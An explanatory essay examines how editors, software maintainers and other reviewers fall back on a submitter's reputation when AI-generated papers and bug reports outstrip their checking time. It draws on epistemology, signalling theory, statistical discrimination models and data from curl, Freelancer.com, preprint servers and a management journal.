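# Institutional reputation as a substitute for verifying AI-generated work

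## Judging the sender when the work cannot be checked

Editors, software maintainers and judges assess work partly by who sent it, because they cannot check all of it. Generative AI has made papers, bug reports and legal filings far easier to produce, but an expert still needs hours to check one, so more now depends on the sender's name. The makers of curl, a free data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, faced this problem in 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the security team, only some of whom work on curl full time, was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team then announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would take no reports in July.

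The *submitter* is whoever sends work for acceptance, even if a machine produced all of it. The *recipient* is the editor, reviewer, maintainer, judge or reader who must decide what to do with it, and the recipient's *checking capacity* is the amount of work they can examine properly in a given time. This capacity runs out quickly, since a single report takes hours to days of work by Stenberg's (2026) estimate in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. He also quoted the company Contrast Security on an AI scan of one large business application. The scan cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, and at half an hour each, reviewing them would take $128,000 of engineers' time.

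*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) expresses the pressure on checking as Λ = RC/B, where R is the number of claims that arrive in a week, C is the time needed to check one properly, and B is the time available for checking that week. If Λ is 1 or less, every claim can get a proper check. Above 1, the chance that a claim gets one falls to 1/Λ. A team with seven reports a week, eight hours' work on each and 28 hours available has a Λ of 2 and can check half of them. B may also shrink. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which models papers as easy to produce and laborious to review, points out that when the same people write and review, a surge in writing draws them away from reviewing.

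Recipients with full inboxes rarely choose at random what to check, although the formula assumes they do. They go by *reputation*, which is what they believe about the quality of a submitter's work before they examine the current piece. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes reputation as a perception that people use to forecast future behaviour from past behaviour. Such forecasts can be wrong. A *track record* is reputation based on the submitter's own earlier work that somebody has checked. *Affiliation* is reputation that a submitter borrows by belonging to a university, company or law firm. *Vouching* is a trusted person's statement that the recipient should admit a newcomer. The essay *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping* describes a possible future in which an unknown person with nobody to vouch for them cannot contribute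 even a bug fix, though its author suspects the tighter restrictions will be temporary.

How much a sender's name is worth depends on the setting. In peer review, an editor and a few reviewers check the work, and the errors they miss mostly harm later readers. At the panel recorded in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), one participant noted that false citations contaminate later literature when other authors repeat them. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an examination of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, which found that at least 50 contained made-up citations that three to five reviewers per submission had missed.

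A software maintainer loses hours to a false bug report and leaves users exposed if he dismisses a real one. The reporter risks little, at worst a ban like the one curl imposed in August on a researcher whose AI seemed to have misled him, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*. In court, by contrast, the judge and the opposing side check a filing, an error can lose a client the case, and the judge can punish the lawyer who signed. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* ranks fields by how far checking has decayed. It puts legal practice just behind clinical medicine, where checking has decayed least, because penalties keep checking worthwhile. A lawyer who signs a filing therefore usually has more to lose than a bug reporter who submits under a username.

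### Why relying on a name can be rational

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that going by the sender's name is often more rational than thinking for oneself. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim p and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig held that B then also has good reasons to believe p, though of an odd kind, because they are not evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A, and a chain of people who rely on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. B's reasons support the belief that A "has conducted the inquiry necessary" to know.

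B could refuse such reasons and form an independent view of everything, but most of those views would be crude and untested. Experts also have to rely on others. Scientists build on results they cannot validate themselves, "for reasons of competence as well as time", and repeat a colleague's experiment only if it is important and something about it seems fishy. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group of 40 people spent another 60 person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced.

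Hardwig's layman could not judge the work even with a free month. A curl maintainer or a journal referee usually could, and defers to the sender's reputation only for lack of time. That deference should end once they have time to examine the report, since their own verdict then counts for more than the sender's name. But Hardwig also wrote that bias and bad faith matter less among peers than between expert and layman, because peers test one another's arguments and catch the offenders. Experts with no time to test anything lose that protection and are temporarily in the same position as laymen.

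None of this tells B which A to trust, and in later work Hardwig called such trust at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed. He imagined a novice faced with two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- signs of interest or bias
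- past track records

A recipient with five minutes per submission has no time for much of this. Weighing arguments takes the longest. As a shortcut, Goldman allowed judging experts by how well they perform in debate, but warned that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

New work seldom has agreement from others behind it, and any such agreement may be worthless. Goldman showed why with Bayes's rule. When expert X believes a hypothesis H, a novice should multiply the odds on H by the probability that X would believe it if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If Y then agrees with X, the novice should multiply again by the probability that Y would agree with X if H were true, divided by the probability that Y would do so if H were false. If Y is equally likely to agree with X either way, that second ratio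 is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Two people who run the same model over the same code and report the same flaw come close to this case. Stenberg listed such duplicate reports among the problems of the AI period.

A submitter's interests are quick to check if they have been declared, and they can matter a good deal. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. But nearly every submitter in a queue wants their work accepted, so knowing their interests rarely helps to tell them apart.

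That leaves credentials and track records, which a recipient can look up in seconds. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence on his list, since a novice can often see afterwards that an eclipse came on the predicted day or that a repair worked, without knowing how the expert did it. He worried about access, because a juror cannot research an expert witness's past. The maintainer is better off than Goldman's novice, because the old reports are in a database and the maintainer is competent to judge them. Credentials depend indirectly on track records. If people who have proved themselves train others, the trainees probably have comparable skill, though some trainers are stricter than others. Affiliation and vouching rest on much the same inference, so the list doesn't help a newcomer who has no affiliation, no one to vouch for them and no record.

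*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to this line of work, questions whether a layperson who assesses the experts reliably ends up with a better justified view. This objection is serious when a recipient adopts the sender's conclusion without checking further. It matters much less to a maintainer who uses names only to decide which report to open first, since reading the report soon corrects a bad guess.

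### When a name is evidence about the work

A name is evidence about a piece of work only if the named person's competence and care shaped it, a condition implied by Hardwig's phrase about conducting the inquiry. Recipients could once more or less assume this because somebody had to write the work, but now that AI can write it, whether the condition holds depends on what the submitter did.

Suppose a security researcher has submitted ten reports, all her own work, and eight described real vulnerabilities. If she also finds and writes up the eleventh herself, eight in ten is a fair estimate of the chance that it describes a real one, because she brought the same skill and patience to it.

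Suppose instead that a model finds the flaw and drafts the report, and she checks it line by line, runs the code and removes whatever fails. Her competence still shapes the result. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026), a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, lists what a good human reviewer catches before filing an AI-generated report: inflated severity, irrelevant claims and sometimes an invented stack trace (the log of what a program was doing when it crashed). *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

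Her record as a writer applies only partly to this kind of work, because checking is a different skill and easy to do badly. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) discusses papers by AI research agents that contain misattributed numbers, which are real values attached to the wrong thing. A reader who confirms only that the number appears somewhere in the data will miss the error. The same paper draws on older research showing that people over-trust automation that appears competent. How much her name is worth therefore depends on how thoroughly she checked, which the recipient seldom sees. Sometimes the timing shows that a check was inadequate. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* observes that someone who opened a 7,000-word paper five minutes ago cannot have read it before assessing it.

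Now suppose she forwards the model's report unread. If the model's raw findings hold up one time in ten, so will the reports she forwards. Her record of eight out of ten no longer applies, because she did none of the work that earned it. In Hardwig's terms, the chain no longer ends with a person who conducted the inquiry. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, similarly argues that no authorship or contributor role can carry responsibility for output that nobody verified. If she wrote half of her reports and forwarded the other half, a recipient who cannot tell which are which should expect only 45 in a hundred to hold up.

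The argument holds even if the model's output is good. Catanzaro finds most AI-generated vulnerability reports pretty good by now. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, rates models about as highly as almost any security researcher in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He concludes that, unless a trust relationship already exists, an inbox of outside reports is about as useful as a model's raw output, which maintainers can generate themselves. If nine in ten of a model's findings held up, the report a researcher forwarded unread would be better than her own work, and the recipient would have good reason to trust the model, but her name would still add nothing. A record of how her forwarded reports had fared would help, for as long as she kept to the same model and set-up.

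A good name is some evidence that somebody read the report, because people with a reputation to lose have a reason to check before they send. But that reason is only as strong as their expectation of being caught, and recipients who trust names check less and catch less. Checking also takes hours that forwarding does not, so the submitters whom recipients have stopped checking are the most tempted to skip it.

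Recipients seem to have noticed that the person responsible for AI-generated work may not be able to explain it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about AI-authored pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), found that reviewers turned to the human who had prompted the tool, but asked for clarification less often than they used to ask an author. The editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* wanted to know whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it and could answer for every claim. They did not set a limit on the amount of generated text.

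### Costly signals

A recipient who knows nothing about a submitter can still look for a *signal*, an observable feature that separates good work from bad because bad submitters find it harder to produce. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when this works. In its example, an employer cannot tell applicants worth 1 to the firm from applicants worth 2. Anyone can acquire education, which teaches nothing useful here, but y units of it cost the less able applicants y in money and effort and the abler ones y/2.

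Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able applicant would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 after paying for the education, so they take the 1 without it. An able applicant would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they get the education. The employer's guess proves correct, and only able applicants have the diploma, even though they learned nothing while earning it. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would have the same result.

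Spence was describing people who apply for jobs only occasionally. People who return to a market repeatedly can build a reputation for accurate reporting instead, so those who depend on signals are mostly newcomers. He also showed that two groups with the same spread of ability can face different education requirements indefinitely, say 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, because the employer learns about each group only from its own members. The same could happen to able submitters outside well-known institutions, who would then need a stronger signal to prove the same ability.

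Education helps the employer tell the two kinds of applicant apart only if it costs them different amounts. If it cost both the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. The requirement could still persist. If there were equal numbers of each kind and the employer believed that anyone without the education was worth 1, the employer would pay 1 to applicants without it and the average, 1.5, to those with it. Every applicant would then buy the education as long as it cost less than 0.5, so the employer would never meet an applicant without it who could prove the belief wrong.

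## Why polish and visible effort no longer identify good work

A well-written manuscript used to work much like the diploma in Spence's example. Authors who understood their subject could produce clear prose, the expected sections and a full set of references more easily than authors who did not, so an editor could put a clumsy or half-finished paper aside within minutes. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort needed to produce a plausible paper acted as a rough filter on the scientific literature. With a language model, both kinds of author can now produce the prose, the format and the appearance of effort about equally easily. These features therefore no longer help an editor tell them apart, just as Spence's employer learned nothing from a diploma that was equally hard for everyone to earn.

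When a quick look reveals less about quality, recipients have to read more. Reviewers can often form a first opinion of whether a paper is new or important from its abstract, as Ma points out, but to check its claims they have to trace the reasoning through the evidence, methods and assumptions. Suppose an editor spends five minutes on each of 100 papers, rejects 60 and has the other 40 read for three hours each. The total is about 128 hours. If polish now hides the weakness of 40 of the 60, then 80 papers need three hours each and the total rises to about 248 hours for the same 100 papers.

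### Job applications that anyone can tailor

The clearest evidence comes from a labour market where researchers could observe the effort behind a text. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data run from January 2021 to July 2024, which includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the job, such as whether the worker had evidently read the details and understood how hard the task was. Near-copies of the same worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged a minute and a half before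 ChatGPT.

In that earlier period, workers wrote more tailored proposals when they took longer than usual. Workers who won jobs with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, that effect had fallen to the equivalent of a $14.85 price cut, and tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating.

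The average proposal score rose from 5.16 to 7.50, and to 11.88 for proposals from the site's own AI tool. Scores also varied more than before, so proposals had not become uniform, but a higher score no longer indicated more effort. Among proposals from the AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Workers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to finish the job well, but employers couldn't see the time spent and could no longer infer it from the text.

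Ratings exist only for workers who got the job, and this comparison includes 1,659 of them from the later period and 8,185 from the earlier one. A 90-word proposal is also easier to fake than a research paper, which should have months of work behind it.

### Complex prose in research papers

For papers, the old signal seems to have reversed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. To identify AI-assisted preprints, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word use in the human and GPT-3.5 versions, and looked for the model's pattern in later abstracts. They measured complexity with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and reversed the scale so that harder text scored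 higher.

More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. It also appeared when Kusumegi and colleagues counted promotional language instead of syllables.

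Complex prose is a good sign in one group of papers and a bad sign in the other, so an editor who cannot tell the two groups apart does not know which it is. The mix of papers is also changing fast. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, across disciplines and in both leading and lesser journals.

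The evidence for the reversal has two weaknesses. The preprints dated from 2023 or later and the observation period ended in June 2024, so many authors had little time to get published. Some reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding machine-written, regardless of the quality of the research.

A better-known result from the same study is less well supported. Kusumegi and colleagues reported that authors posted more papers after adopting AI, with increases of 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The increase ranged from 24% to 89% across groups of authors and was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's adoption to the first month in which the detector flagged one of that author's abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026)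 that this dating rule produces an increase by itself.

If the detector flags any one paper with probability *p*, it flags at least one of *n* papers with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.2, an author who posts one paper in a month has a 20% chance of being flagged, and an author who posts four has a 59% chance. The supposed month of adoption therefore tends to be productive. The months before it contain no flagged paper, so they tend to be less productive, and output seems to rise after adoption even if AI had no effect.

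Renault and colleagues reconstructed the analysis for arXiv and found an average rise in output of about 43%. When they flagged papers at random instead, they still got about 35%. Flagging every abstract containing an ordinary word such as "data" gave about 45%, and running an AI detector on papers that predate ChatGPT still gave 12%. They do not deny that AI may raise output, but the 24–89% range is poor evidence of how much. Their objection concerns the date of adoption, so it does not affect the finding that the link between complex writing and publication reversed.

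### What one journal's editors saw

A journal's files are better evidence because they include rejected papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report on 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews at *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. This may understate the increase since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because the earlier period includes a year when ChatGPT was already available.

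Pangram, a commercial detector, scored each abstract from 0 (human writing) to 1 (AI writing). Nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human, which suggests few false alarms. The editors also ran the detector on the full text of 230 manuscripts, and those with high-scoring abstracts scored high throughout. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell after ChatGPT, so papers with more AI writing account for all of the growth, and by February 2026 they were the majority.

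Gartenberg and colleagues also report a decline in writing quality, measured mainly by Flesch Reading Ease, which fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the same formula to measure complexity, which used to accompany good research. Both groups find that AI text is harder to read, but they disagree about whether that makes it worse. Editors' decisions are a better guide to the quality of the papers. The table covers first submissions since ChatGPT's release.

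| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors evidently could still recognise weak papers, and they probably did so without knowing which ones AI had written. But this required the journal to expand its deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputies handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

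Heavy AI writing may reflect differences between authors more than the effect of AI on a paper. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision. Authors with weaker papers may rely on AI more, or the editors' view of the author may have influenced their decisions. The data cannot separate these explanations. The editors would use the detector's score to flag papers for a closer look, not to replace polish as a quick filter. They expect that authors would game the score if it triggered automatic rejection, and that it will become less informative if models learn to write better.

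More than 30% of recent reviews also show some use of AI. Compared with other reviews of the same manuscript, and with the same reviewer's other work, AI-heavy reviews were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. They had no detectable link to whether the editor rejected the paper, though the estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from a 9-point fall to a 15-point rise in the rejection rate between fully human and fully AI reviews. Gartenberg and colleagues think it very likely that editors ignore these reviews and rely on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. If so, an AI-heavy review does little to help the journal check the paper, and the editor has to make up for it.

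### More submissions, and reviewers who decline

Other journals have grown too. *The Verification Bottleneck* collects the figures for 2025:

- Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions, about 20% more than in 2024.
- Springer Nature received 3.1 million, an increase of more than 30%.
- arXiv received 284,486, an increase of 14%.

Elsevier's published articles grew by only 10%, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of its parent company's results call, which means that journals rejected much of the additional work. Submission totals overstate the number of new papers, since publishers win authors from one another and a rejected paper counts again at the next journal. They also do not show how much of the growth is due to AI. At *Organization Science*, career incentives seem to have played a part. After a ranking based on a prominent list of journals appeared in 2005, some business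 schools published more in those journals. These schools later increased their AI-assisted submissions more than comparable schools did.

Meanwhile, reviewers have become harder to recruit. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites data from one large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, which implies that the number of accepted invitations barely changed. This trend began before generative AI. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already fallen from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

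### How cheaper research can leave less of it verified

Journals could try to restore the old filter by demanding more from authors, such as further experiments or larger datasets. Peter Achim's model in *The Verification Bottleneck* explains why this can fail even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Three groups make choices in it:

- Researchers know how good their own projects are, but the editor does not. They choose a project's *scope*, or how much it attempts, which the editor can see at no cost. More scope costs more to produce, and AI lowers that cost.
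- The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. She wants as much verified knowledge as possible, meaning scientific value that review has established, from the hours that reviewers offer.
- Reviewers are volunteers, who offer more hours when an average hour establishes more knowledge.

Researchers in the model get credit for whatever review establishes, so they want a deep review. The editor wants to reserve the most valuable combination of scope and review for stronger researchers. She can do so as long as producing the additional scope would take a weaker researcher more effort than the gain from that combination would justify.

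Suppose a project of scope *x* takes *x*² units of effort to produce, and the editor expects a scope of 1 from weaker researchers and 2 from stronger ones. A weaker researcher needs 4 − 1 = 3 extra units to imitate a stronger one, so she won't do it if the better treatment is worth less than 3 to her. Now AI cuts the effort for every project to a quarter. Imitation takes only 0.75 extra units, and the editor would have to demand a scope of about 3.6 from the stronger researchers to raise that to 3 again. Reviewers would then have to examine all the additional material. Achim proves that if the editor insists on keeping a fixed difference in rewards, the reviewing time required eventually exceeds any budget.

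The reviewer does better to narrow the gap between how much review strong and weak papers get. Giving strong papers less review than they merit, and weak papers more, leaves weaker researchers with less reason to imitate stronger ones. In some versions of the model, she ends up treating everyone alike. Past a certain level of technology, she therefore establishes no more knowledge per hour of reviewing than before, and often less.

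When reviewers get less in return for their work, they offer fewer hours, which further reduces verified knowledge. If the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, and 1% fewer hours means 0.5% less verified knowledge, the total loss is a third larger than the loss from the editor's problem alone.

The result reverses if the editor can see how good each project is. Nobody can then gain by imitation, and reducing the effort of production only helps researchers take part, so verified knowledge and reviewing hours rise or stay level. The number of researchers is the same throughout. The decline therefore comes from hidden quality and would occur without a flood of submissions.

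Some of the assumptions are debatable. In the main version, AI makes research easier to produce but does not speed up reviewing, although Achim also shows that better checking tools would raise both verified knowledge and the supply of reviewers. The model treats a deep review as a reward, which fits an honest author with a mediocre project better than one who hopes that nobody will look up the citations. The model also isn't based on data, so it can't be used to determine whether peer review has reached the level of technology at which the decline begins, and the decline may level off. Even if less knowledge gets verified, society could still be better off because research is easier to produce.

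### What is left to sort by

An editor in this position would benefit from information about quality that researchers cannot manipulate and that is available before the editor sees the paper's scope. Achim shows that such information becomes more valuable as papers become easier to produce. The submitter's name is an obvious candidate, but it helps only if it predicts quality and is hard to borrow or buy. The alternatives are to charge for submissions or to find easier ways to check the work itself.

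Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation after ChatGPT arrived. The site scores each worker, mostly on past performance there, and lists applications in order of score. Employers see this order and much of the work history behind it, but not the score itself. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting their price by $27.96. Afterwards it helped as much as a cut of $46.24, and the score still predicted a five-star result, while tailoring did not. Some of this shift may be due to crowding. The average job drew 29 applications in the earlier period and 63 in the later one, and an employer who reads only the top of a longer list favours high scores without meaning to.

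Reputation was a poor replacement for what the proposals used to reveal. Galdin and Silbert estimated that workers' observable characteristics, including their reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had signalled. When they simulated the earlier market without informative proposals, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers who had never won a job on the site, and so had no track record there, sent 21% of applications in the later period, up from 13%.

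In science, Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. Judging papers by their polish was already unfair to good researchers who wrote in a second language. Editors at *Organization Science* rejected papers without review about 32 percentage points more often when all the authors worked in countries where English is not the native language. AI writing did not narrow this gap, though it might have been expected to help these authors. Many of them work at institutions that an editor elsewhere may not know, so sorting by affiliation could also disadvantage them.

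## How a submitter's reputation sorts a queue

A recipient who cannot open every submission will usually find more good work by starting with people who have sent good work before. In a hypothetical example, a software project receives 100 bug reports and has time to check 20. Ten come from reporters the maintainers know, and 40% of those are valid, meaning they describe a real vulnerability. The other 90 come from people the maintainers don't know, and 5% of those are valid. On average, the queue contains 4 valid reports from known reporters and 4.5 from unknown ones.

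If the maintainers pick 20 reports at random, they can expect to find a fifth of the 8.5 valid ones, or 1.7. If they instead check every report from known reporters and then ten of the others, they can expect to find 4 valid reports from the known reporters and 0.5 from the others. That total of 4.5 is about 2.6 times as many for the same work, but they leave unread 4 of the 4.5 valid reports from unknown reporters.

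Now suppose the unknown reporters start using AI and send 270 reports instead of 90, with no more valid ones among them.

| Reports from unknown reporters | Valid reports found in random order | Valid reports found with known reporters first | Unknown reporters' valid reports left unread with known reporters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 4.0 of 4.5 |
| 270 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 of 4.5 |

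The flood barely affects maintainers who sort by name, and they now find about 7 times as many valid reports as they would in random order. But under either rule, it reduces the chance that somebody opens a newcomer's valid report, from 20% to 7% in random order and from 11% to under 4% if known reporters come first. With the flood, most newcomers' valid reports would go unopened even in random order, and sorting by name roughly halves their chance of being opened.

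The known reporters also have to keep up their standard. If they too tripled their volume without sending any more valid reports, their reports would take up all 20 checks. The maintainers would find only 2.7 valid reports and would open no reports from newcomers.

### Weighing the name against a quick look

Maintainers can judge a report by skimming it as well as by the reporter's name. Suppose that after a minute's reading, 80% of valid reports and 30% of invalid ones look promising. Of 1,000 reports from unknown reporters, 50 are valid and 950 are not. Of these, 40 valid reports and 285 invalid ones look promising, so a promising report from an unknown reporter has a 40 in 325, or 12%, chance of being valid.

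This is Bayes's rule, worked out by counting. In symbols, let π be the share of valid reports in the reporter's group, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that a valid and an invalid report look promising. Then

P(valid | promising) = π*a* / [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*].

For an unpromising report, 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* take the place of *a* and *b*.

| Reporter | Before the look | If the report looks promising | If it looks unpromising |
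|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 40% | 64% | 16% |
| Unknown | 5% | 12% | 1.5% |

An unpromising report from a known reporter is thus more likely to be valid than a promising one from a stranger. A report's odds are the chance that it is valid divided by the chance that it isn't. A promising appearance multiplies the odds by *a*/*b*, here 2.7, and an unpromising one multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), here 0.29. A report's appearance can therefore change its odds by a factor of 9.3. The reporter's reputation can change them by a factor of 12.7, since known reporters start at odds of 2 to 3 and unknown ones at 1 to 19. Reputation outweighs appearance whenever its factor is larger, as it is here.

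A more revealing look would reverse the order and put the stranger's promising report first. If 90% of valid reports looked promising and only 20% of invalid ones did, the look would separate promising reports from unpromising ones by a factor of 36. But once the unknown reporters have tripled their volume, only 1.7% of their reports are valid, and reputation separates known from unknown reporters by a factor of 39, so even the better look would no longer put the stranger's report first. AI therefore favours known names in two ways. It makes a quick look less revealing, as happened with tailored job applications, and it lowers the share of strangers' work that is worth opening.

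### Accurate averages and misjudged individuals

Economists call this kind of inference *statistical discrimination*. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe it as using an observable trait, such as group membership, in place of a relevant one that the decision-maker can't observe. It doesn't require prejudice. Most of the theory concerns employers and job applicants. It began with Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973, who gave different accounts of how statistical discrimination produces inequality.

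In Phelps's account, an employer sees a test score that equals the applicant's true ability plus a random error. If ability and error both follow a bell curve, the employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = σ² / (σ² + σₑ²).

Here σ² is the variance of ability within the group and σₑ² is the variance of the error. The noisier the test, the more the estimate depends on the group.

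The formula also applies to an editor who skims and scores papers. Suppose papers from well-known universities have an average quality of 60, papers from elsewhere have an average of 40, and both variances are 100, so that *w* is one half. A paper that scores 70 then gets an estimate of 65 if it comes from a well-known university and 55 if it doesn't. Both estimates are right on average for papers with that score from that group. But a paper whose true quality is 70 scores 70 on average wherever it comes from, so the editor underrates it by an average of 5 points if it comes from a well-known university and 15 if it doesn't. If AI makes skimming less reliable and the error variance rises to 300, *w* falls to a quarter and the estimates for a score of 70 become 62.5 and 47.5, which widens the gap between them from 10 points to 15.

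A group can also lose places in the queue when its work is just as good on average but harder for recipients to judge. Suppose the work of two groups averages 50 in quality, and the editor's estimates have an error variance of 100 for authors in her own field and 300 for authors in an unfamiliar one. Her estimates for the unfamiliar authors stay close to 50 because she has little basis for rating anyone much higher or lower. About 8% of the familiar authors get an estimate above 60, compared with 2% of the unfamiliar ones. Above 65, the shares are 1.7% and 0.13%, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1.

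An editor who receives more submissions but has no more reviewers has to raise her standard in this way. Cornell and Welch proved a general version of this in 1996. In Fang and Moro's summary, as the number of applicants per place grows, the probability that the better-known group takes every place approaches one.

The treatment also affects how hard people try. In a model by Lundberg and Startz that Fang and Moro also describe, workers choose how much to invest in their skills before they meet an employer, and they invest in proportion to *w*. If a worker's score counts for a quarter of the estimate rather than half, they gain half as much from improving, so they invest half as much.

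Arrow's account requires no initial difference between the groups, because a low opinion of a group can be self-fulfilling. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modeled this with employers who assign workers to a better or worse job after seeing a noisy test result. An employer who thinks fewer members of a group are qualified demands a higher score from them. That lowers members' return on becoming qualified, so fewer of them do.

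Newcomers to a software project could fall into the same trap. Imagine that 5 in 100 check their reports carefully because they enjoy it, 45 would do so if it benefited them, and 50 never would. Reports are valid if checked carefully and invalid otherwise. The maintainers take the quick look described earlier (80% of valid reports and 30% of invalid ones look promising) and open a report only if it then has at least a 20% chance of being valid.

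- If the maintainers believe that 5% of newcomers' reports are valid, even a promising one has only a 12% chance, so they open none. Care earns nothing, only the enthusiasts take it, and an occasional spot check would confirm the 5%.
- If the maintainers believe that half are valid, a promising report has a 73% chance, so they open it. Care now pays, 50 newcomers in 100 take it, and the maintainers are right again.

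The newcomers in the two cases differ only in what they expect from the maintainers. Incentives can also disappear at the opposite extreme. In Coate and Loury's model, people have no reason to become qualified if their whole group gets the better job regardless of test results. A submitter so well known that recipients accept the work unread is in the same position.

Coate and Loury found that requiring employers to promote both groups at the same rate sometimes ends their low opinion of one group. But employers may comply by lowering the standard for that group, and its members may then see less point in acquiring the skills, so that the low opinion survives or even gets worse. A project that reserves some of its *checks* for newcomers runs less of this risk, since an invalid report still fails once somebody examines it. However, in the original queue of 100 reports, the maintainers find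 on average 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 fewer valid reports for each check they move from a known reporter to an unknown one.

### How a newcomer becomes known

A newcomer can't start a track record until someone opens one of their reports. If maintainers read known reporters first, an unknown reporter who sends only valid reports would need nine attempts on average before the maintainers opened one in the queue of 100, and 27 in the queue of 280. Some recipients require a track record in advance. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, set a minimum track record for bug reporters.

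Treating all newcomers alike is more necessary online because someone with a bad reputation can often return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, showed that people can still cooperate in these conditions if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from those who have established good reputations. On a bug tracker, for example, if new accounts got a better hearing than accounts with a string of false reports, anyone with such a record would open a new account. The maintainers can deter this only by treating newcomers little better than known offenders. Honest newcomers lose out, and Friedman and Resnick found that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when people can change names freely.

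A project may lose little at first by ignoring newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but made under 2% of the changes. The project would lose more later if some of them would have become regulars. Another study it cites, of 294 projects, found that one-time contributors' success rate had fallen 18% below the rate the researchers would otherwise have expected. The cause could be worse contributions, less patient maintainers or both.

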